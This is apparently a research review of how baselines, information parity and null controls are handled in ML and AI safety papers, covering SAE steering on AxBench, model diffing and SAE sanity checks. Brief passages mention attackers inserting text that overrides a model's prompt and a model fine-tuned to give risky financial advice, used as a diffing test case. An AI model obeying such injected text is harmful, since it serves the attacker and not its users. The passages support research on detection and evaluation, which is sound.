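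Leaving out the efficient-baseline rule narrows the gap to 54% versus 29%. The remaining gap could come from a real difference between the fields, the small sample, or how each team treated doubtful cases. When Yang and Wang counted every doubtful case as a failure, their rate rose from 29% to 86%.

The result also depended on the judge. Yang and Wang reviewed the verdicts themselves and counted 11 failures instead of eight. Two models from another company classified the same records, and one of them labeled 32 articles as speed claims and 21 of those as having unequal quality. Agreement between the original two models was only 0.35 for equal quality and 0.28 for efficiency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and Wang conclude that their rate cannot be compared with the 79%. It is safer to read their rate as a lower estimate from one set of judges.

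### What re-running the code adds

Yang and Wang also tested released code for eight methods on a single computer, which allowed them to measure what the articles left out. They examined two methods in depth. One of them, Optimize Any Topology (OAT), generates layouts in the way that image generators produce pictures. They changed one part of the comparison at a time:

1. The timings published with OAT imply that it is 134 times faster than the conventional program on a grid of 256 by 256 cells.
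2. With both released programs on Yang and Wang's own computer, it was 79 times faster.
3. With an efficient version of the same conventional algorithm, it was 19 times faster.
4. When they stopped the conventional program as soon as its design matched OAT's, the advantage fell to between 1.5 and 3.5 times, depending on the test problems and the exact definition of a match.

The last step favors the conventional program, because it stops the program at a point a user could identify only in hindsight. But most of the original advantage had already disappeared by the third step, where the only change was better conventional code. The other method examined in depth lost its advantage entirely and took two to six and a half times as long as the conventional program to reach designs of the same quality.

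Those two methods were not part of the random sample. Seven of the 28 speed claims in the sample came with a link to public code, and Yang and Wang got the code for six of them to run. Two of the six methods kept their advantage over the conventional code from the same article, one lost most of it, one fell behind, and two could not be compared at equal quality. In the case that held up most clearly, the published speedup was only 1.16 times and the conventional code was already efficient.

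The method that lost most of its advantage is a network that estimates how well a material conducts heat. The article's timings imply a speedup of at least 2,280 times. On Yang and Wang's computer, the network was at least 320 times faster than the article's own conventional solver, but only 3.6 times faster than a standard direct solver. A reader of the text can easily miss a gap this large, and the language models had judged that the article compared methods at equal quality and only suspected a problem with its solver.

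Neither audit's headline rate includes the time spent on training. If generating data and training a network takes time *C*, the conventional program takes time *t* per problem, and the network is *s* times faster, the network saves *t*(1 − 1/*s*) per problem. It has to solve *C* / [*t*(1 − 1/*s*)] problems before it saves any time overall. Yang and Wang estimate that OAT needs up to 5.3 million uses to make up for its training time on the larger grid.

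### What AI agents can check

Re-running code by hand is slow, so several teams have tried using AI agents instead. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. One central result, a margin of error and a limit on computing time were set in advance for each paper. Four agents attempted every paper once, and a separate language model graded the attempts from the agents' logs and output files. The table gives the success rate of the best agent in each group.

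| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The agents usually gave up early, and failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, it ran the right experiment but got a result outside the margin. No human repeated the experiments, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper was at fault in those 76 cases. They also left out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so stronger agents might do considerably better.

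For *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,463 results from 36 papers that the 2026 ICML conference had singled out, and asked five people to reproduce each result separately. About 70% of the results matched the published number. For another 12.5%, the experiments ran but gave a different number. The rest could not be run because something was missing or broken, or because they needed too much computing power.

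Four agents then tried to reproduce the results that the humans had confirmed. On average, they succeeded in 76.4% of cases with only the paper and its released code, and in 92.6% with a package containing repaired code, installation instructions, launch scripts for each experiment and a written guide. These rates are much higher than those in *RECLAIM*, partly because Wang and colleagues had removed every result that humans could not reproduce.

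The repairs show common problems in released code. One paper did not explain how to combine several measurements into the number in its table, so an agent added them up and reported 60 instead of 15. One repository's code gave all 10,000 test images the same label without warning. In a third case, the paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001 but the code used 0.001. An agent-assisted comparison found 238 such contradictions between papers and their code, though humans did not check all of them.

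Neither study examines the baselines. Wang and colleagues deliberately tested only the numbers for each paper's own method, and Salunkhe and colleagues checked one central result per paper. Extending either study to the baselines would not reveal which ones are weak, because an agent that faithfully runs an untuned baseline will reproduce its poor score. Wang and colleagues note that reproducing a number does not establish that the result is scientifically valid.

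A failed attempt to replicate a paper is not strong evidence against it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed on several papers whose results the team is confident are sound. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a public event in which agents examined 2,226 conference papers. Automated judges found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of them, but different teams sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same paper.

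### Agents that build their own baselines

To check whether a paper made the right comparison, an agent has to build an alternative that the authors may never have tried. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 do this for 36 studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals, each of which proposed a deep learning method for a scientific prediction problem. Five times for each study, the agent received the data and had to write a program that could run in 30 minutes on an ordinary processor without using any pretrained model.

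They score the new baseline by how much of the published method's advantage it recovers:

(baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the most common answer. If the trivial rule is right 50% of the time, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the baseline recovers 38 of the published method's 40-point gain over the trivial rule, or 95%. The median share recovered across the 36 studies was 95.5%. In 12 studies, the typical attempt matched or beat the published method.

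One third is a striking share for leading journals, but it does not measure how often baselines were weak. A study may have included a strong baseline and reported little or no improvement over it. The agent could also see the published score for most tasks, which gave it a target, and its programs were not always simple, since almost a third used a neural network library. All 36 studies had made their data public, and studies that did not may be better or worse. Still, this check is much more useful for finding papers that deserve a closer look than reproducing the reported number.

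### Whether a rate exists for AI safety papers

The closest thing to a count of weak baselines in AI safety papers is a small pilot study. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, used a single coder to examine ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the method. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0% to about 28%. Navaie plans to extend the study to at least 30 papers with two coders. The study does not record how strong the baselines are, so even the full version will not show how often they are weak.

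Other reviews of the field count other things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare techniques. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews 383 papers to map the topics safety researchers work on. *Frontier Lag* (2026) checks whether published evaluations of AI capabilities make clear which model version was tested and how.

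Applying the 79% from fluid equations to AI safety would be a mistake, because McGreivy and Hakim trace many of the inefficient baselines to causes specific to their field, such as machine learning researchers not knowing the best numerical methods. Safety researchers generally know how to write a prompt or train a probe, so they should find it easier to produce a decent baseline. But they can also choose among many models, tasks and scores, whereas the measure used for fluid equations, speed at equal accuracy, is fairly clear. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

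McGreivy and Hakim attribute much of the problem to the many choices researchers make during a project and to a preference for positive results, both of which also exist in AI safety. The audits are therefore a good reason to check the baseline in any safety paper, but they do not measure how often safety papers use weak baselines.

Re-tests of individual safety methods can't provide that number either, because researchers tend to re-test results they already doubt. Suppose a share *p* of all papers would fail a re-test, and researchers are *k* times as likely to pick one of those as to pick a sound paper. The share of failures among the re-tests is then

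*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Let *k* be how many times as likely researchers are to re-test a result that would fail as one that would hold up. If 80% of re-tests fail, the failure rate across all papers is 80% when researchers choose at random (*k* = 1), 50% when *k* is 4, and 29% when *k* is 10. Nobody knows the value of *k* for AI safety. It is larger if researchers are less likely to publish a re-test that confirms the original result.

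A re-test can still determine whether a particular technique beats a particular baseline, and it often shows why an earlier comparison wrongly favored the technique. If the technique is widely used, this matters regardless of how common weak baselines are across the field.

A random sample of about 100 papers would be enough to estimate how often baselines are weak to within roughly ten percentage points. The sample could be drawn partly from the 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*, but newer work would have to be added. Judging whether each baseline is weak would be harder than collecting the sample. In topology optimization, the text alone was not enough to tell whether the baseline was efficient for more than half of the speed claims. The judges would need to re-run the experiments in many of the safety papers with baselines they had tuned themselves.

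## Giving the baseline the same information

In 2005 Hal Daumé, a researcher in natural language processing, gave a talk at MIT about BayeSum, a new method for summarising documents. Regina Barzilay, another researcher in the field, asked whether any of the baselines had access to the same information as BayeSum. BayeSum used a source of data that none of the baselines had, so its lead might have come mostly from the data rather than the method. In the published paper, the baselines had the data too.

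Two methods have equal information if they get the same labelled examples, the same access to the model's internal activity and the same help from other models. Tuning both methods equally does not make up for a difference in information, because a method can't use data it never receives, however well it is tuned.

Suppose a new probe for detecting lies learns from 500 labelled conversations, while the baseline is a language model with a prompt written without looking at any of them. The researchers could let the baseline use the labels too, by putting some of the labelled conversations in the prompt or using them to choose between several prompts. Internal access is harder to equalise, because a prompted model cannot read another model's internal activations. If the probe still wins when both methods have used the labels, readers learn that internal access is useful, which may be what the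 paper set out to show.

### Separating the information from the technique

A new technique and a new source of information often arrive in the same paper. To tell their effects apart, researchers can run both methods with and without the information. These are invented scores for the lie detector:

| Method | No labelled conversations | 500 labelled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 72 |
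| Technique | 61 | 75 |

A paper that compared the technique with labels to the baseline without them would report a gain of 15 points. Twelve of those points come from the labels, which the baseline could also have used. The technique adds three points when labels are available and one when they are not.

Sometimes only the new technique can use the new information, so the table has no result for the baseline with that information. The paper can then show only that the combination of technique and information works. Daumé still recommends separating their effects as far as possible, but admits that few people want to report that 90% of their gain came from new data.

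### What each method received in AxBench

The long dispute over steering with SAEs is largely about what information each method gets. It began with AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues from the first section, which used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each of its 500 concepts per layer is the written description of one SAE feature, so the SAE always has a feature that is supposed to match. When users think of a concept themselves, the SAE may not have one.

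Difference-in-means is the simplest of the methods that learn from labelled examples. If *h*₊ is the model's activity on one of *n*₊ pieces of text that express the concept, and *h*₋ its activity on one of *n*₋ pieces that do not, the steering vector is

*w* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*₊ − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*₋

The same *w* can also detect the concept in a new text if researchers use it as the coefficients of a linear probe.

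The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. For ratings *a*, *b* and *c*, this is 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of answers scored this way from its own runs. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer got full marks for concept but zero for instruction, so it scored zero overall.

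The table shows each method's steering score on the larger model and whether the method learned from labelled examples of the concept. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to its internal activity instead of changing its weights.

| Method | Labelled examples | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | yes | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.630 | 0.401 |
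| LoRA | yes | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | yes | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | no | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | yes | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The methods did not have equal information. The fine-tuning methods had 72 training examples for each concept, with answers written by a stronger model. Prompting had no training examples and could not read the model's activity. Its only help was a prompt for each concept, written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The SAEs had comparable help, since a language model had also written their feature descriptions.

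Prompting's win is more convincing because it had less information than the steering methods, so extra information can't explain the win. Prompting also had less tuning. The steering methods could try 14 strengths per concept and keep the one the judge rated highest, while prompting had no strength to adjust.

The comparison between SAEs and difference-in-means is less fair. Difference-in-means steers better, but it learned from labelled examples and the ordinary SAE did not. The last row of the table partly corrects for this by using the labels to choose the SAE feature, which greatly improved the SAE's detection but did not improve its steering.

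### Filtering out features that cannot steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They find that the features that respond to a concept in a text are mostly different from those that make a model write about it. Labelled texts help to find the first kind, which is useful for detection, but steering needs the second.

They propose an output score to measure how strongly a feature affects what the model writes:

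1. Project the feature onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 words it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and record how likely those words are to come next.
3. Turn the feature up strongly and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked of those words rises.

Calculating a feature's output score takes one extra pass through the model and no labelled examples, so it doesn't give the SAE more supervision. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and averaged the steering scores of the rest on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B.

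| SAE result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but part of the improvement appeared without any filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered run already showed three quarters of the gain. Compared with the unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The paper suggests two reasons why its unfiltered scores differ from the published ones: it had to use new test instructions because the originals were not public, or the judging model is unstable. Either would affect every method, so the other methods might also have scored higher if they had been rerun.

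The filter also changes which concepts count towards the SAE score. Arad and colleagues report that SAEs now score highest among methods that work on internal activity at layer 31, at 0.470 compared with 0.401 for ReFT-r1. The SAE score averages only the concepts that passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 score averages all 500. Some concepts may be easier to steer towards with any method, and the filter may favour those.

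A user has to do something about the rejected concepts. If a filter accepts a share *c* of them, the SAE scores *s* on those, and a fallback method scores *r* on the rest, the average over all concepts is

*cs* + (1 − *c*)*r*

If a filter accepted 40% of concepts with an average score of 0.546, and the user had no fallback for the rest, the average over all concepts would be 0.22, which is below difference-in-means at layer 20. With ReFT-r1 as the fallback, the SAE would help only if it beat ReFT-r1 on the accepted concepts. Arad and colleagues could test this by averaging the ReFT-r1 scores over the same concepts. Knowing in advance which features will fail is still useful, because the user can switch to another method before wasting effort.

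AxBench's public leaderboard has the same problem on a smaller scale. Wu and colleagues rank HyperSteer, a later method, first with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting at 0.894. But HyperSteer has results for only two of the four layers. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.014.

### Choosing features with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen published their rebuttal of AxBench in May 2026. They argue that SAEs did poorly because the feature descriptions were often wrong. Their alternative uses posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post with its topics. The tags serve as labels. For each of eleven forums, from cooking to law, the procedure has five steps:

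1. Measure on what share of each post's text a feature is active, and predict that a tag applies if the share exceeds a threshold.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags. The measure is a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how many predictions were right) and recall (how many tagged posts they caught), adjusted so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, and features with a low output score.
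4. Keep the 50 best pairs of a feature and a tag.
5. Try 20 steering strengths for each pair and choose the best by cross-validation, which means that the responses used for the choice are always separate from those used for the score.

They ran this on two layers of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, with roughly three to four times the published SAE scores, but less well than prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model.

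The paper takes some precautions against misleading results. It develops the procedure on one layer and seven forums, holds out the other layer and four more forums for testing, and re-runs prompting on the new labels. But its conclusion that SAEs match LoRA needs several qualifications.

The SAE's features were learned without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen used thousands of tagged posts to decide which feature represents which concept, so the method is now supervised. This removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that a user can steer towards a concept without collecting examples of it. LoRA also learns from labels, so comparing the two can be fair, but both should receive the same labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare the SAE with a difference-in-means vector, which they could have computed from the tagged posts in a few minutes by subtracting the average activity on posts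 without the tag "baseball" from the average on posts with it. If that vector steered as well as the chosen feature, the tags would explain the improvement and the SAE would be unnecessary.

The SAE and LoRA scores were also measured on different concepts. The LoRA score comes from AxBench, where the concepts are SAE feature descriptions. As *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out, these are often very fine-grained. Tags such as "baseball" or "dinosaur" are simpler, and prompting did clearly better with them than with the original descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might also have improved if they had trained it on the tags.

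Finally, the SAE was scored only on pairs that passed the filters. Results on the 50 best of many thousands of possible pairs are weak evidence of how often a user would find a good feature for a concept of their own choosing. One of Jørgensen and Hansen's tests suggests that this selection matters. Features chosen by the procedure steered better than random features when both used the original descriptions. Those descriptions came from the same source, so better labels cannot fully explain the difference. The procedure also seems to pick features that are easier to steer with.

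LoReFT is a stronger fine-tuning baseline than LoRA. On the larger model in AxBench, it scored 0.777 and 0.764, compared with LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the procedure on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, they failed to steer it well.

The rebuttal shows that SAEs can score higher than they did on AxBench. Some SAE features steer a model much better than the average feature does, and labelled data can help to find them. Better selection may raise the scores further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual practice of choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best one for steering. The paper's title also claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the evidence for that is weaker. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better on the same concepts, and the SAE beat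 the other baselines only on concepts they were not tested on.

### How AxBench set the steering strength

Jørgensen and Hansen give another reason for the low SAE scores in AxBench. They say Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features. Different features need very different strengths. A strength that is too low leaves the concept out of the answer, and one that is too high turns the answer into repetition. Either failure can make the harmonic mean zero, so using a single strength for 500 concepts would have put the SAEs at a serious disadvantage.

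The AxBench paper describes a different procedure, which chooses a strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half. Wu and colleagues' published instructions for running the code also use an evaluation set to choose the strength before the final test, but they don't specify whether each concept gets its own. If the paper's description is right, both teams tuned the strength separately for each concept. The remaining differences are that one team tried 20 strengths instead of 14 and judged them on more responses.

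Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggests that steering strength was not the main problem. They took 100 random features with their original descriptions, as in AxBench, and got SAE scores largely consistent with the published ones. This run probably used the same search over 20 strengths as the rest of their experiment. If so, careful tuning of the strength did little for SAEs until the features and labels also changed.

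Choosing the strength by the judge's ratings uses feedback on how well the method works for a particular concept. Researchers could give prompting the same feedback by writing 20 prompts per concept and keeping the one with the best ratings. Neither paper does this, so both probably understate how well prompting can do.

Researchers can also choose the settings for a concept without using that concept's own ratings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a lighter fine-tuning method on AxBench, and chooses the learning rate for each concept using the scores on the other 499. This matches the situation of a user who has experience with a method but cannot rate trial answers for every new concept. Researchers can choose between the two procedures based on which user they have in mind, as long as they use the same procedure for every method.

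### Whether prompting is an unfair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. On this view, prompting benefits from a vast amount of earlier training with human feedback, while an SAE is limited to what can be found inside the model. They also accept that prompting's advantage matters for most practical purposes.

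In AxBench, the SAE also benefits from instruction training. It steers the same instruction-trained model, and two of the three ratings, relevance to the instruction and fluency, depend on skills the model acquired through that training. Anyone who wants to steer a chatbot already has such a model, so prompting needs no extra training, while the SAE needs a large training run of its own. If the claim is that SAEs are a good way to control a model, prompting is a relevant baseline because a competent user would try it first.

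The objection is stronger for other claims. To test whether a feature represents baseball, researchers should check whether turning it up makes the model write about baseball more than turning up a random feature does. It does not matter for this test whether a prompt would have worked better. Some users also cannot rely on prompts, for instance because an attacker can insert text that overrides them. A benchmark for that purpose should include such attacks and still test prompting against them, since leaving prompting out would hide how much it fails.

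Other steering methods have since overtaken prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) first measured how a prompt changes a model's internal activity. Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that the model had written with a steering prompt, ran it through the model with and without that prompt, and calculated the difference in activity. The difference was large on some pieces of text and close to zero on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, which may partly explain why it does worse than prompting.

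They therefore trained a steering method to imitate the prompt. It replaces the fixed strength with one that depends on the activity *h*:

*h* → *h* + α · max(0, *u*·*h* + *b*) · *w*

The model learns the numbers *u*, *b* and *w* for each concept. If *u*·*h* + *b* is negative, the method does not change that piece of text. When applied at every layer, the best version scored 0.871 on AxBench's layer 20 concepts for the smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. For the larger model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The gain on the smaller model came with a noticeable drop in relevance to the instruction.

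The information was unequal here too, this time in favour of the new method, which learned from 72 example answers per concept. The prompting score is the original one from AxBench, where the prompt contained no examples. A fairer baseline would include a few of the same examples in the prompt. On a test of formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections, imitation also did worse. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting followed 85.7% of the instructions and the best steering method followed 71.9%. On the smaller Gemma model, steering was slightly ahead, with 68.7% to prompting's 66.8%.

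Heyman and Vandeputte also tested prompting and steering together, which shows what steering would add for a user who already has a good prompt and avoids the question of whether prompting is a fair baseline. With both methods, Gemma-2-9B followed 93.1% of the formatting instructions, over seven points more than with the prompt alone, and its answers were almost as coherent. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the combination raised the rate from 72.5% to 89.8% but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

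Prompting may also become easier to beat as models grow, at least on this benchmark. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) finds that trained steering vectors still improve on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, while prompting levels off. The evidence covers only two model sizes, and the vectors are trained on labelled examples. The ordinary SAE remains far behind both methods.

### Describing how two models differ

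Giving the baseline the same information matters just as much when the task is to discover something about a model. Model diffing means finding differences in how two models behave, without deciding in advance what to look for. A developer might use it to check whether a new version of a model has developed a dangerous behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both start from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and produce hypotheses such as "model A gives shorter answers".

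In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. Software groups similar differences, Gemini turns each group into a hypothesis, and a vote within the group decides which model the hypothesis describes. The SAE method feeds the answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which SAE features are active. It selects the features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini describes them.

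Kempf and colleagues adapted both the SAE method and the baseline from earlier papers, and several of their changes made the comparison more even. The original SAE method read only the answers, so it could not distinguish a "yes" to "Should I help my friend?" from a "yes" to "Should I hurt my friend?". Kempf and colleagues gave it the prompts as well, which the baseline also read. They had it produce 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to match the baseline's output, and used Gemini to put both sets of hypotheses in the same style. They also gave the baseline a new grouping procedure. Both methods therefore had the same answers, prompts and helper model, but the SAE method also used a 70-billion-weight model to read the text.

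They scored the hypotheses on five criteria:

- Accuracy: when the behaviour appears in a new pair of answers, how often the hypothesis names the right model.
- Frequency: how often the behaviour appears at all.
- Interestingness: how valuable the difference would be to know about, rated from 1 to 5 by three language models.
- Abstraction: whether the hypothesis concerns general behaviour or details such as punctuation, rated in the same way.
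- Acceptance rate: how many hypotheses a judging model confirms on the answers that produced them.

Accuracy and frequency come from 500 prompts that neither method had seen. Earlier work merged them into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears every time but identifies the right model in only 55% of cases. The shared score hides that the first behaviour is rare but could be dangerous, while the second identifies the model barely better than chance.

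The three test cases were a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives the clearest differences in average scores that the paper reports as numbers.

| Criterion and test case | Language-model baseline | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two Gemini versions | 63.4% | 72.3% |
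| Frequency, assumed gender | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, risky advice | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, assumed gender | 4.17 | 2.71 |

Three of these four differences favour the SAE method, but the frequency result is based on only 15 hypotheses. The two methods were closer elsewhere, and both averaged above 87% accuracy on the fine-tuned models. The baseline was consistently more abstract and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform comparably overall, which is a fair summary of the averages but doesn't mean that the baseline did better.

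More abstract hypotheses are not always better. The newer Gemini version used more tables. The baseline described this as "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method mentioned the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. The baseline's description is easier to act on, but someone looking for a small change in formatting might prefer the SAE method's. The SAE method also explicitly identified that the newer version used more mathematical notation. Only the baseline detected that the risky-advice model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 496 for the original.

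Both methods identified the risky advice but missed the assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues checked whether the answers contained any sign of it. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. The researchers collected 200 new answers to each of those prompts from the original and the fine-tuned model, and found that both assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. On questions such as what to wear to a wedding, however, the fine-tuned model did show the assumption. The two methods had therefore received the same information, which did not reveal the assumption. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen for the purpose, or access to the models' internal activity, might have revealed it.

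## Controls that leave out the claimed ingredient

Even when a technique and its baselines get equal tuning and information, the technique can win for a reason its authors did not intend. Most technique papers attribute the effect to a particular ingredient, such as the features an SAE has learned. A null control is a version of the technique with that ingredient removed or randomised and everything else unchanged. Researchers run it to see whether the effect still appears.

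Suppose the authors of the invented lie detector, which scored 80 on factual answers, claim that it reads the model's own knowledge that a statement is false. They could run three different comparisons:

- A rival method, such as a second model prompted to spot lies, shows a user which detector to choose.
- An ablation removes one part of the detector, such as one of the layers it reads, and shows how much that part contributes.
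- A null control trains the same detector on a network with random weights, which has no knowledge of what is true.

If the null control scores 77, the detector mostly picks up something other than knowledge, probably the way lies are worded. An ablation could easily fail to reveal this. If researchers deleted the detector's input, its score would collapse, but the deletion would remove both the wording and the knowledge, so the drop wouldn't show which one the detector relied on.

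The share of the score that does not depend on the ingredient is

(control − guessing) / (technique − guessing)

When 1% of honest answers are wrongly flagged, guessing catches 1% of lies, so the null control achieves 76 of the detector's 79 percentage points above guessing, or 96%. The test therefore hardly measures whether the detector reads the model's knowledge. The detector may still read it, because on lies worded exactly like honest answers, the null control might catch only 1% while the detector still catches 80%.

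### Random directions in place of learned features

SAEs are a good case for a null control, because nobody has a list of the true features to check them against. An SAE rebuilds a model's activity *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, a fixed list of numbers, and *z*ⱼ is how active the feature is on the current piece of text. The SAE's encoder computes the activity, and its decoder stores the directions. Training is supposed to find features that correspond to concepts the model uses.

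Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls that restrict this learning:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that make features active are random. Only the directions and the activation thresholds learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting value has fallen below 0.8 is pulled back. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

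The controls were trained on the same 500 million tokens and with the same settings as ordinary SAEs, and the two were compared on four common metrics. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. The description score is how accurately a language model can predict, from a written description of a feature, which texts activate it. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

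The table gives three of the four scores for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On the description score, the trained SAE got 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

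Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs is only roughly true. Their headline figures use the best control for each metric (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing), and no single control does well on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues also trained each version three times and compared a trained SAE with a control in 30 pairs across two models. The trained SAE was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30 pairs, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

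The probing result is still damaging. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen decoder, whose directions are random, keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance.

Editing scores are harder to interpret. The score averages two parts, whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One control on Llama-3-8B had zero reconstruction and probing no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On that model, the metric barely separates a working SAE from a broken one.

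At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the metric has more room. If doing nothing scores 0.5 there too, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, while the soft-frozen decoder keeps all of it. Learned directions therefore do seem to matter for editing, and the soft-frozen control may do well because it still contains some of them. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

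*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *r* is the random start and *u* is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. Each feature can thus reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within 0.8 of a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a partial match is still possible. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681, so a small learned part seems to be enough for most of the score.

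In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs find the true features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on it. All four reproduced 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three controls alongside it and report the gap on each metric separately.

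### Controls that are too easy to beat

An early forum post on SAEs, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, had already used a random control. It compared learned features with random directions and found that language models could describe the learned features better. Part of that advantage might have come from a threshold that turns off a feature when it is only weakly active, but the learned features still did better without it. The random directions in that comparison were not combined with any trained components. In Korznikov and colleagues' controls, half of the SAE is random and the other half is trained to work with it, which makes these controls much harder to beat.

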